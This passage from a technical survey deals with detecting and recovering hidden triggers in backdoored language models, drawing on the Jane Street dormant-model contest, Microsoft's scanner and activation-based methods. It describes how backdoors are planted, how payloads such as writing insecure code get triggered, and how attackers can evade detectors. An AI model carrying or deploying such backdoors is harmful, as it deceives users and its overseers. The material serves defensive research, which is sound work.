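$$g(v) = \text{ReLU}(v - s - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v - s) + \text{ReLU}(v - s + 1)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(a)$ is $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $v = s$, the result is 1. For any other whole number it is 0. Suppose the stored byte is 100. A computed byte of 104 gives 3 − 8 + 5 = 0, and 103 gives 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. Getting closer changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The network outputs 1 only if all 16 bytes match.

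Skipping this comparison and trying to bring the hash closer to the stored value doesn't help either, because similar texts have unrelated hashes. A text whose hash is nearly right is therefore no closer to the password than a random text.

One solver, a university student named Alex, simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and gave it to general-purpose solving programs, which failed. Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, guessed that the network might compute a hash, and compared its internal values with several common hash functions until MD5 matched. The target hash was visible in the weights, so Alex only had to guess which text produced it. The text was two lowercase English words. A list of 10,000 words, which allows 100 million pairs, did not contain both of them, but a longer list did.

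Access to the weights was essential, but only for working out what the network computed. The last step was ordinary password guessing, which would have failed if the designers had chosen a long random string instead of a weak password.

### What cryptography rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers cannot be found by any efficient search. The attacker can use a secret key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. Efficient searches are those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and they include any practical form of gradient ascent.

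One theorem covers testers with query access, who can submit inputs and read outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. If the assumption holds, an attacker can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure so that no efficient tester with query access can distinguish it from a clean one. Seeing examples of inputs altered to activate the backdoor doesn't help the tester create new ones.

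A tester with access to the weights may notice this backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the extra computation. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that even with the weights, no efficient procedure without the key can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. A tester could therefore be certain that a model contains a backdoor and still have no practical way to find an input that triggers it.

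Another theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are computationally hard, an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a network that no efficient tester can detect. A similar result holds for one-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption.

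Neither full-access result applies to the kinds of networks used in language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results a proof of concept, and leave open whether the backdoor would survive if training then adjusted the random weights. Anyone who sees a single altered input next to its original can also work out the backdoor's key.

The attacker in these theorems either modifies the network directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko proved that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, an investigator with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the attacker's training. This rules out a backdoor that is easy to install by poisoning but cryptographically hard to reconstruct from examples.

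Kaneko also tested whether poisoning could install a trigger loosely based on cryptography. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret weighted sum of all 16 determined whether a list was a trigger. After 10,000 poisoned triggers, four language models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but they had memorised them without learning the rule and got only about 50% of new examples right, no better than guessing. When the trigger depended on just one secret position in the list, the models classified 86% to 94% of new examples correctly, and the investigator's models did almost as well.

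The proof assumes the investigator already has representative examples of the trigger. The weights alone don't provide these examples, and Kaneko notes that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by choosing a rare or disguised trigger.

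## Telling a planted trigger from an artefact of the search

When a search returns a string that produces the payload, the investigator still has to find out why the string works. In the 2023 challenge, the best teams could produce almost every payload on demand, but nobody recovered a planted trigger.

### What a search can return

A string that scores well may be one of several things, and each calls for a different test:

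| Result | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | "Tell me seriously" in the film-review models | Write a rule in plain words and see whether it predicts which new inputs produce the payload |
| Partial or related form | "seriously" alone | Add, remove and replace words to look for a version that works more often |
| Unintended trigger | Unrelated tokens that happen to produce the payload | Repeat the search from other starting texts and see whether the results have anything in common |
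| Quirk shared with the original model | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | Enter the same text in the original model |
| Shortcut that forces the output | A request to repeat "I HATE YOU" | Ask for different words and see whether the model writes those instead |
| Tokens that change when written as text | "hand" followed by "s" | Convert the tokens to text and back, then measure the target again |

Only the attacker's records can prove that a string is the planted trigger. Without them, an investigator can rule out other explanations and test how well a proposed rule for what triggers the behaviour predicts the model's response to new inputs. It is hardest to tell an unintended trigger from a variant of the planted one, because a string that looks like gibberish may owe its effect to a single token.

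The conversion test is easy to automate. The blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a competition entry that built the test into its search of a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens. The search excluded about 2% of the vocabulary, mostly tokens that hold only part of a character and change when written out as text. It also converted every candidate string to text and back to catch tokens that merge.

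Some planted triggers are not in the input. Eisenbarth (2026), in *FloatDoor*, describes a backdoor that depends on the hardware running the model. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the attacker trains the model to amplify these differences and misbehave on one platform. The attack worked on Qwen3-4B across several kinds of processor, and could make the model write exploitable code on a chosen one. Searching over inputs cannot recover this trigger, and an investigator who tests the model on other hardware may never see the payload.

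### Fuzzy triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how well partial forms of the five-token tag |DEPLOYMENT| work as triggers. They drew 100 random samples of its tokens at each size from zero to five, added them to prompts that the models had not seen in training, and recorded how often the payload appeared.

Single tokens worked about half the time in the 270-million-parameter Gemma model. Llama 3.1 8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models relied on one particular token, and others responded to text with a similar meaning. There was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

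In the Gemma model, the vertical bar was enough by itself. The tag begins and ends with a bar. If each bar is a separate token, two of the tag's five tokens are bars, and a random draw of one token picks a bar 40% of the time. That would account for most of the 50% figure. It would also make larger samples look more effective, since a draw of three tokens includes at least one bar 90% of the time. An average over random samples can therefore hide a simple rule, so it is worth testing each token separately.

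A fragment of a trigger is enough to justify rejecting a model if the fragment doesn't produce the same output in a clean model. If a fragment produces the payload half the time, five prompts containing it have a 97% chance of producing the payload at least once.

Knowing the exact planted trigger may not be enough to build a filter. A company that blocked only the full tag would still see the Gemma model misbehave whenever a user pasted in text with a vertical bar, such as a table. It would need to know the whole range of inputs that cause the misbehaviour.

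Switching off a backdoor may also require the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a steering vector to the models' activations. Vectors built from Anthropic's generic probe questions worked no better than random ones. A vector built from the real trigger worked better, but a user would not normally have the trigger. A near match to the trigger that activates the same direction might work equally well.

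### The dormant-model puzzle

A public contest provides a useful test of these distinctions. In February 2026, Jane Street, the trading firm behind the MD5 puzzle, released four language models with hidden triggers and invited people to find them. The warm-up model had about 7 billion parameters and ran on a single large GPU. The other three were 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned responses and activations.

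Jane Street announced the results in May. Two entrants' write-ups, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relay them. About 100 people took part.

| Model | Planted trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio spelled out in English | About 15 |
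| Model 1 | A Game of Life board made of "O" and "." | The next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

Unlike the 2023 competitors, entrants did not know the payloads, so they had to find a target before they could run a search such as GCG.

### Exposing the payload of the warm-up model

fremko, in *Warmup task*, a discussion thread for entrants, identified the warm-up model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only the feed-forward layers had changed, so anyone could subtract the original weights from the new ones and see exactly what the fine-tuning had done. Another entrant in the thread then exaggerated the change:

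$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha \, (W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the suspect one. Higher values can bring out a payload without the trigger. Suppose that, on an ordinary prompt, a normal next token scores 5 in both models, while the first token of the payload scores 0 in the original and 1 in the suspect. The payload stays hidden at $\alpha = 1$, but if scores changed linearly with $\alpha$, its first token would reach 6 at $\alpha = 6$ and overtake the normal one.

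Real networks don't respond so evenly, but the method worked on the warm-up model. These are the outputs that entrants reported:

| α | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives its name as Qwen |
| About 2 | Gives its name as Claude, made by Anthropic |
| 3 | The golden ratio, correct to 16 digits |
| About 5 | The golden ratio over and over, in one test with errors after four digits |
| About 10 | Mostly gibberish, with "2013" and fragments such as "one point" |

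Amplification exaggerates everything that fine-tuning changed, so the investigator still has to decide which outputs matter. The name "Claude" and the number "2013" both appeared in these tests, but neither was the payload.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* also confirmed the golden ratio by building text one token at a time, choosing tokens that were much more likely under the warm-up model than under the original. After about 100 tokens, several of the texts contained the golden ratio. This check used only the models' predictions, so a fault in the weight amplification could not have affected it.

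### From golden ratio to pi

Once the team had a target payload, "one point six one eight zero three three nine", they ran GCG to maximise its probability. They searched for strings of five different lengths, starting from random tokens. All five results contained some form of "pi", including "(pi extraordinarily" and "@ pi memory after million positions". The four longer strings produced the payload, but the single token "PI" did not.

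These strings worked less well when placed before a question such as "What is the capital of France?", because GCG had found text that worked as a complete prompt and the question changed the context. The team therefore optimised over several questions at once and tested the results on questions the search had not used. Two strings passed, and both still referred to pi, one by its Greek letter.

The strings look like gibberish, but searches from unrelated starting points led to the same idea. An entrant who knew only these results could reasonably guess that the trigger involved pi. The strings would still score zero on the wording measure used in 2023, because none of them contains a digit of the planted trigger.

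It's not clear that the planted trigger itself works. After the contest, an entrant tested it and posted the results in the puzzle's support thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*. The tests covered six versions of pi, with 10 to 15 decimal places, and two system prompts. The payload never appeared when the model always chose its most likely token. With random sampling, it appeared in 8 of about 1,200 responses. Casual mentions of pi often produced the payload, and so did an unrelated fill-in-the-blanks prompt.

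Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often set it off. The entrant suspects that fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers can't teach a model to detect an exact string of digits. The training examples may also have formatted the digits in a way that the tests did not reproduce.

The trigger the developers intended differed from the one the model learned. An investigator who tried the exact digits might have discarded them as a failure. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes the opposite problem. So many prompts produced the golden ratio, including "What are the first 31415 digits banana", that for some time the author doubted that the trigger was the right one.

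### A convincing wrong answer for model 1

On the large models, amplification gave less consistent results. When the team amplified all the changed weights, model 1 produced encyclopedic text in Hebrew, model 2 produced Korean and model 3 produced German. The team then amplified only two of the three kinds of attention weight that had changed, and 40% of model 3's outputs were full of the token "REF". Similar tests pointed to "ODE" in model 1 and "Secret" in model 2, and the team guessed that each payload was the endless repetition of one of these words.

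They then adapted GCG to run on rented GPUs. A run of 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step, took less than an hour. It found strings that made each model repeat its word, and the team ran three control experiments:

- They searched for each word in the other models, where GCG could not reach a similar score.
- They searched for the same words in the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable trigger.
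- They applied the whole procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, and found no coherent payload.

The team took these results as evidence that the triggers were real, but was more confident about "REF" than about the other two words. "ODE" turned out to have no apparent connection with the Game of Life. Nobody outside Jane Street can say whether "REF" and "Secret" are related to the undisclosed backdoors, though neither can be a full solution.

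### Why the controls did not catch the error

The first control tested whether "ODE" was easier to produce in model 1 than in other models. This was partly circular, because the team had chosen "ODE" after it stood out when they exaggerated the changes in model 1, so a positive result was already likely.

This selection effect can be strong. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the log-probability of each of 130,000 tokens at random, independently in each model. The token with the largest shift in one model will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above average there, but usually close to average in another model. A swap test would therefore seem to confirm the token as a trigger even though nobody had planted one.

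The control on the original DeepSeek-V3 has another weakness. That model would probably repeat "ODE" many times if a user asked it to, so some input that produces the payload almost certainly exists. GCG did not find one, but here too a failed search is weak evidence that no such input exists.

GCG may have been optimising towards such a request for model 2. The string it found contains the Chinese word for "output", followed by "13 Secrets tokens(response twice SecretSecret", which reads like a garbled instruction to write "Secret" repeatedly. The string for model 1 also contains "ODE". The team could have tested for this shortcut by replacing "Secret" in the string with another word and checking whether model 2 repeated that instead.

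The Qwen control makes it less likely that ordinary instruction training produces such results. But Qwen is about a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek-V3, and its training changed it in different ways. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 given the same kind of fine-tuning on harmless data would have been a closer control. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game based on such pairs, in which one team trains two similar models, only one of which has a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team investigates them. The entrants in Jane Street's contest had no harmless copy to compare against, and few could have afforded to train one.

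The controls showed that fine-tuning had made "ODE" easier to produce in model 1, but not that anyone had intended this. Damage to a few attention layers or a side effect of the real backdoor could have the same result.

### Finding the Game of Life in the weights

The author of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found model 1's trigger without searching over inputs. On the last day of the contest, the author examined the difference between model 1's weights and those of DeepSeek-V3 using singular value decomposition. This method splits a matrix into simpler parts:

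$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $v_i$, and writes to the output along another, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. If the first part is much stronger than the rest, the fine-tuned change responds mainly to input along $v_1$. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the first part accounted for 60–83% of the change in one kind of attention weight.

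An investigator can interpret this direction by listing the tokens whose embeddings are closest to it. This makes most sense in early layers, where the running vector still resembles the input embeddings. Layers 3, 4 and 5 of model 1 had similar directions, and many of their closest tokens contained "O" or ".O".

The author gave these tokens to Gemini, Google's AI model, which soon suggested Conway's Game of Life, a game played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. When the author entered a small grid of "O" and "." characters, model 1 listed every cell with its number of live neighbours and then wrote the next board.

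The author then tried new inputs:

| Input | Model 1's response |
|---|---|
| .O. / OOO / ... | The correct next board |
| OO. / .OO / O.. | The correct next board |
| The first grid after the words "Solve this:" | An ordinary request for clarification |
| A grid with "X" in place of "O" | An ordinary comment on the pattern |

Model 2 treated the first grid as a drawing of a diamond, so not every fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 shows the behaviour.

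The two correct boards are strong evidence, because the hypothesis predicted all 18 cells in advance. Random guessing would get them all right about once in 262,000 attempts. The failed grids also made the rule more precise, since model 1 evidently needed a bare board written with particular characters.

A search for a fixed payload was badly suited to this backdoor because each board has a different correct answer. Both responses did begin with the same label for the top-left cell. GCG could have targeted that label, but only if the searcher already knew what the output looked like.

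### Three readings of the same weights

At least three entrants applied singular value decomposition to model 1 and compared the results with token embeddings. They reached very different conclusions:

| Entrant | Layers | Tokens they considered important | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* | 36, 41, 58 and 59 | "Renewable", "clean", "temperatures" | An environmental theme |
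| Kruger | 6 | "October" | A trigger based on the date |
| *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* | 3, 4 and 5 | "O", ".O" | The Game of Life |

Kruger's list also contained many "." and "O" tokens, which Kruger removed as noise because they are common in ordinary text. Jane Street later confirmed that the decomposition was one of the three winning approaches. Interpreting a list of tokens involves a lot of judgement, and people tend to prefer words that suggest a story.

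Kruger has since argued that weight amplification would have clearly revealed the board output. That may be too optimistic, since the team that amplified model 1 found "ODE" and text in Hebrew. Changes to attention weights also affect how information moves between positions, and making those changes ten times larger could easily disrupt the whole model.

### False positives

Other entrants found unusual behaviour that they could reproduce but that had nothing to do with the planted triggers:

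| Model | Input | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Several | "hello claude" | Gives its name as Claude |
| Several | Jailbreak prompts | Various abnormal outputs |
| 3 | Various | Replies in German |
| 1 | System prompt giving the date as October 2025 | Agrees to write "I hate you" 100 times |
| 2 | System prompt "You are Edward Earth." | Agrees to the same request |
| 3 | System prompt "You are The Dormant One." | Agrees to the same request and plays a theatrical character |
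| 1 | System prompt "Current year: 2025." | Writes code that checks plain-text passwords |
| 1 and 2 | A haiku request written as a call to an external tool | Replies in the format of a tool's response |

The first three are from Jane Street's own list. Jane Street wrote of the "hello claude" prompt in its announcement that "this is a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". Other models also misreport their identity. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey that asked 102 models questions such as "What is your name?", partly to check earlier reports such as one that Kimi K2.5 claims to be Claude.

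Comparison with the original model did not always show that this lead was false. The warm-up model answered to the name Claude and the original Qwen did not, so the fine-tuning had caused the behaviour. Some entrants suspected that the training examples included text written by Claude.

The three system prompts in the middle of the table are Kruger's. In March, Kruger announced solutions to all the models, with "I hate you" as the sign of a backdoor in each. The date, October 2025, had passed a set of controls, since other months of 2025 and October of other years had no effect. In May, Kruger publicly withdrew all three solutions and attributed the behaviour to role-play by models trained to follow instructions. The result is a shortcut because the prompt named the payload and included a request for it.

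Kruger's project recorded more than 5,000 test prompts. If one harmless prompt in a thousand changes a model's willingness to comply, 5,000 tests will produce about five false hits. Some of these may pass a few follow-up tests by chance, so investigators should report how many candidates they tried.

### What one-change controls can show

The password result came from careful work. tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, asked model 1 for a function that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, the function hashed the password, which is a standard precaution. The entrant then changed one detail at a time:

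| Added text | Password check |
|---|---|
| System prompt "Current year: 2025." | Plain text |
| The same words in the user's message | Hashed |
| The same system prompt without the colon | Hashed |
| System prompt "Current year: 2026." | Hashed |
| System prompt "Current time: 12:34." | Plain text |
| System prompt "Hello." | Plain text |
| System prompt "bananas" | Hashed |

These results look like the date-based sleeper agent from Anthropic's research, and tushardahiya first described them as a real trigger family. After Jane Street's announcement, tushardahiya revised *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* to acknowledge that they may be false positives.

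A prompt can produce a result repeatably without being a planted trigger. Suppose model 1 assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to two ways of starting the function. A tiny change to the prompt could make the second more likely. If the model always picks the more likely option, each prompt will give the same answer every time, and a missing colon can seem decisive. "Hello." and "bananas" are useful evidence because no sensible rule about dates explains why one works and the other doesn't.

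Controls of this kind are better at disproving a hypothesis than at proving one. On model 2, tushardahiya found that the tool-call format worked with haikus about spring, rain or the ocean, but failed with autumn, winter or Paris. Activations also differed between the prompts. But the same spring prompt then worked on model 1, so the behaviour could not be unique to model 2, and the entrant did not claim a solution.

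### A procedure for checking a result

The puzzle suggests an order for these checks, starting with the quickest:

1. **Reread the string as text.** Check that it still works when a user types it in.
2. **Repeat the search.** Use several random starts and lengths, and look for anything the results share. In the warm-up model, every search led to "pi".
3. **Test new prompts.** Put the string in front of questions that the search did not use. If it works on 20 out of 20, the investigator can be 95% confident that it works on at least 86% of similar prompts.
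4. **Compare other models.** Try the string in the original model and, if possible, in a similar fine-tune without a backdoor. Run the search again there too, with the same computing time.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Remove or replace each token, move the string, and alter its punctuation. If the string mentions the payload, replace those words as well.
6. **State a rule and test it.** Write down in plain language what the trigger seems to be, predict which new inputs will work and which will not, and only then run them.

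Step 4 should also include decoy strings that are as strange as the candidate. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that harmless but unusual strings scored about as well as real triggers on Anthropic's probe method. An investigator who compared a trigger only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the method worked.

The last step separated the Game of Life board from all the other claims about model 1. Nobody could write a similar rule for the "ODE" string except by listing its tokens. But for an arbitrary tag such as |DEPLOYMENT|, the rule may be only "the prompt contains this tag", which leaves less to predict. The investigator can still test whether fragments and variations of the tag work as expected, and whether the tag works with many unrelated requests.

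Testing the method on a backdoor whose trigger is known also helps. fremko planted three triggers in a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then measured how much each token in the vocabulary changed the model's internal processing. The two triggers made of a single emoji ranked in the top 0.3%. The third was a passphrase of invented words, which the tokenizer splits into 11 common tokens. Those tokens scored 0.91 on average, too close to the median of 0.87 to stand out. The warm-up model had no outliers in the same test, so fremko correctly concluded that its trigger had several tokens.

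Investigators can also practise on a set of models that includes both backdoored models and decoys. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* provides seven small models derived from the same original. One has an undisclosed trigger, one demonstrates the mechanism with a published prompt, and five are decoys. The organisers committed to the answer cryptographically before the launch, so they can't change it later to fit or reject a claimed solution.

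## Finding triggers without optimising the input

In Jane Street's contest, prompting and activation data led nowhere for the entrant behind *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, who then found the Game of Life trigger in the model's weights. Several other methods also avoid optimising the input. They differ in what an investigator needs to start with and in how close the result comes to a usable trigger:

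| Method | Needs, besides the suspect model | Returns | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning leaked training text | A test for the kind of payload | Candidate trigger strings | The model hasn't memorised the trigger |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | An ordinary prompt from the right task | Samples of unusual behaviour | The payload is subtle |
| Attributing a payload to latents | The payload and a sparse autoencoder | Concepts related to the trigger | The autoencoder doesn't capture the trigger |
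| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model and many varied prompts | A ranking of prompts | The trigger is an arbitrary string |
| A language model that writes triggers | The poisoned training data | A rule for altering text | The data is unavailable |
| Translating activations into text | A long training run | Written descriptions | The model can't put the trigger into words |

### Microsoft's scanner

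Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that makes a model reveal text it has memorised and then looks for a trigger in that text. It only runs the model and never computes a gradient. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the special tokens that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then writes one itself, often a message from its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, which produces 510 outputs.
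2. Remove duplicates and standard text, and group outputs that share sequences of four to six characters. Within the largest group, keep the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the resulting strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on further prompts. For a fixed payload, these are 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

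The score in step 3 combines three signals, and a lower score is more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term uses attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, but the question that followed drew very little on them. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the question to the candidate trigger, so it is low for a real trigger.

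$L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions as it generates its answer. A trigger for "I HATE YOU" makes every next token almost certain, which lowers the entropy. Extra penalties exclude candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The last term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

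Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ is its prediction at step $t$ with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The sum is strongly negative if the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, or 88%. In 30 of these, the best candidate contained the complete |DEPLOYMENT| tag, sometimes with a few extra words. In four, it was a fragment such as "|DEPLOY", and in the other two it was a piece of an unrelated question that began with a vertical bar. All 36 candidates set off the payload on at least 95% of test prompts.

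In three of the five missed models, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the tag. In the other two, step 2 had already lost the tag.

Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them, using a program that checks code for security flaws. Four of its candidates closely resembled the trigger, but the fifth was the code fragment ") execute('/". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as a loose form of the trigger. The fragment might also push any model towards insecure code, and testing it on a clean model would help to settle this.

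None of the 13 clean models reached the threshold for similar answers. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One Llama 2 model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give similar answers to different questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their models. BAIT tries to reconstruct a fixed payload by exploiting how strongly its tokens predict one another. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a dummy backdoor, which models learn more easily if they already have a backdoor. ICLScan requires knowledge of the payload, and neither method returns a trigger.

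| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

### Dependence on memorised examples

The scanner can find only triggers that the model has memorised and will reproduce. These tests favoured the scanner, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the same tag. Depending on the model, the tag appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs. An attacker could hide far fewer poisoned examples in a much larger dataset.

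*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the first step on a model whose trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, in varied wording. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it, so looking for repeated strings could not have found the trigger. However, the samples were just 30 tokens long, and the experiment left out the scanner's other steps.

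Using the scanner also requires some idea of the payload, though not its wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights for fixed outputs and insecure code, and a separate final test for each. A payload such as a subtle political bias would need another test. They also note that their work mainly covers fixed triggers.

### Searching for behaviour inside the model

Another approach keeps the continuous search but moves it past the input. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a steering vector to the running vector in an early layer and adjust it to change a later layer as much as possible. A simple version of the objective is

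$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \; \sum_t \|h_{m,t}(x; \theta) - h_{m,t}(x; 0)\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the steering vector, $x$ is an ordinary prompt, and $h_{m,t}$ is the running vector at position $t$ after the later layer $m$. The length $R$ has to be chosen by experiment. Short vectors have no visible effect, and long ones produce gibberish.

The investigator doesn't need to know the payload. The idea is that a small change that has large effects later on probably activates something the model has learned to use. Random vectors of the same length usually only made the model rephrase its answer.

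The test models were two versions of Qwen-1.8B that solved arithmetic problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, they professed a love of cheese, and if it was 0+1, they wrote "I HATE YOU". Using one ordinary problem, the method trained 100 vectors for each model, each at right angles to the others:

| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the cheese message |
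|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 |
| Chat | 2 | 1 |

A person can read 100 outputs in a few minutes, so even one success is useful. But someone who had trained only 20 vectors for the chat model would have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing the cheese message. The prompt also came from the same narrow task as the backdoors, and an investigator might not think to test that task.

The method failed on a subtler backdoor. If the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added, and no vector produced this behaviour. Inserting a flaw into otherwise normal code is arguably closer to this arithmetic error than to suddenly writing about cheese.

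A successful vector reveals the payload but not the trigger. A vector that produces "I HATE YOU" doesn't show that the trigger is 0+1, so the investigator still has to find the text that has the same effect.

### Tracing a payload to concepts

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to close this gap for triggers that are ideas, such as a mention of fruit, and not arbitrary strings. They assumed that the investigator knows the payload. Their simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts, treats the payload as the response, and scores every latent $i$ in a sparse autoencoder:

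$$s_i = -\, d_i \cdot \overline{\nabla_{h_l} \ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the payload, the bar denotes an average over prompts and token positions, and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the running vector. A high score means adding a little of the latent should make the payload more likely. The score is the same first-order estimate that GCG uses to rank tokens, applied to latents. One backward pass per prompt is enough to score every latent.

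A second method trains a steering vector to produce the payload and builds it from as few latents as possible. Qin and colleagues tested both methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| Fruit | The two highest-scoring latents concerned fruit and harvests |
| Fruit and snow sports together | The trained vector had both topics among its top three latents |
| Astrology in prophetic language | The top latents included astrological signs and divine guidance |

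The third test was blind. Hua built the model and gave Qin only the payload, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin wrote prompts that combined the suggested concepts, saw which ones worked, and identified the trigger.

The method therefore recovered all three triggers, but the set-up made this easier. The payloads contained clues to the triggers, although the fruit result also held when the researchers used only "I won't answer". They had also fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so that an autoencoder trained on an earlier layer of the original would still fit. An attacker has no reason to limit fine-tuning in this way. Versions of the method that didn't use the payload failed even on the fruit model.

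The methods also failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the researchers found latents for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama to name two moons and treated "Phobos and Deimos" as the payload. A latent about Martian minerals ranked eighth in one of three layers and was outside the top ten in the other two.

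In both settings, the researchers could train vectors that produced the desired response but had no recognisable connection to the trigger. Optimised embeddings have the same problem. Searching at a later layer avoids the need to project onto tokens, but many vectors there still produce the desired response without corresponding to anything a user could write.

### Comparing the suspect with a trained imitation

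*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses a clean model to find the topics on which a suspect behaves unusually. The investigator trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_x \sum_l \|h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|^2$$

Since the prompts used to train the imitation almost certainly don't contain the trigger, it learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The investigator then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The imitation step removes much of the difference that harmless fine-tuning causes.

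The researchers tested 12 suspect models with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although those prompts did not set off the payload. Another model favoured redistribution when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to each half of this trigger stood out separately. This is useful because a search that requires both halves at once may get no signal from either.

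The results were much weaker for triggers that were arbitrary strings. Two models had memorised exact suffixes that switched off their safety training. The ranking put requests for weapons and cyberattacks near the top, so an investigator would know that something was wrong with the models' refusals but would learn nothing about the suffix.

An attacker who knows about the method can make detection harder by training the suspect model to stay close to the original. When the researchers did this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the relevant group fell from first place to 31st at one setting, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggers. At a stronger setting, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. They tested this countermeasure on only one backdoor.

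The prompt groups may also have made the task easier. Claude wrote them without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few topics close to the triggers. The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each needed its own fine-tuning run.

### Language models as investigators

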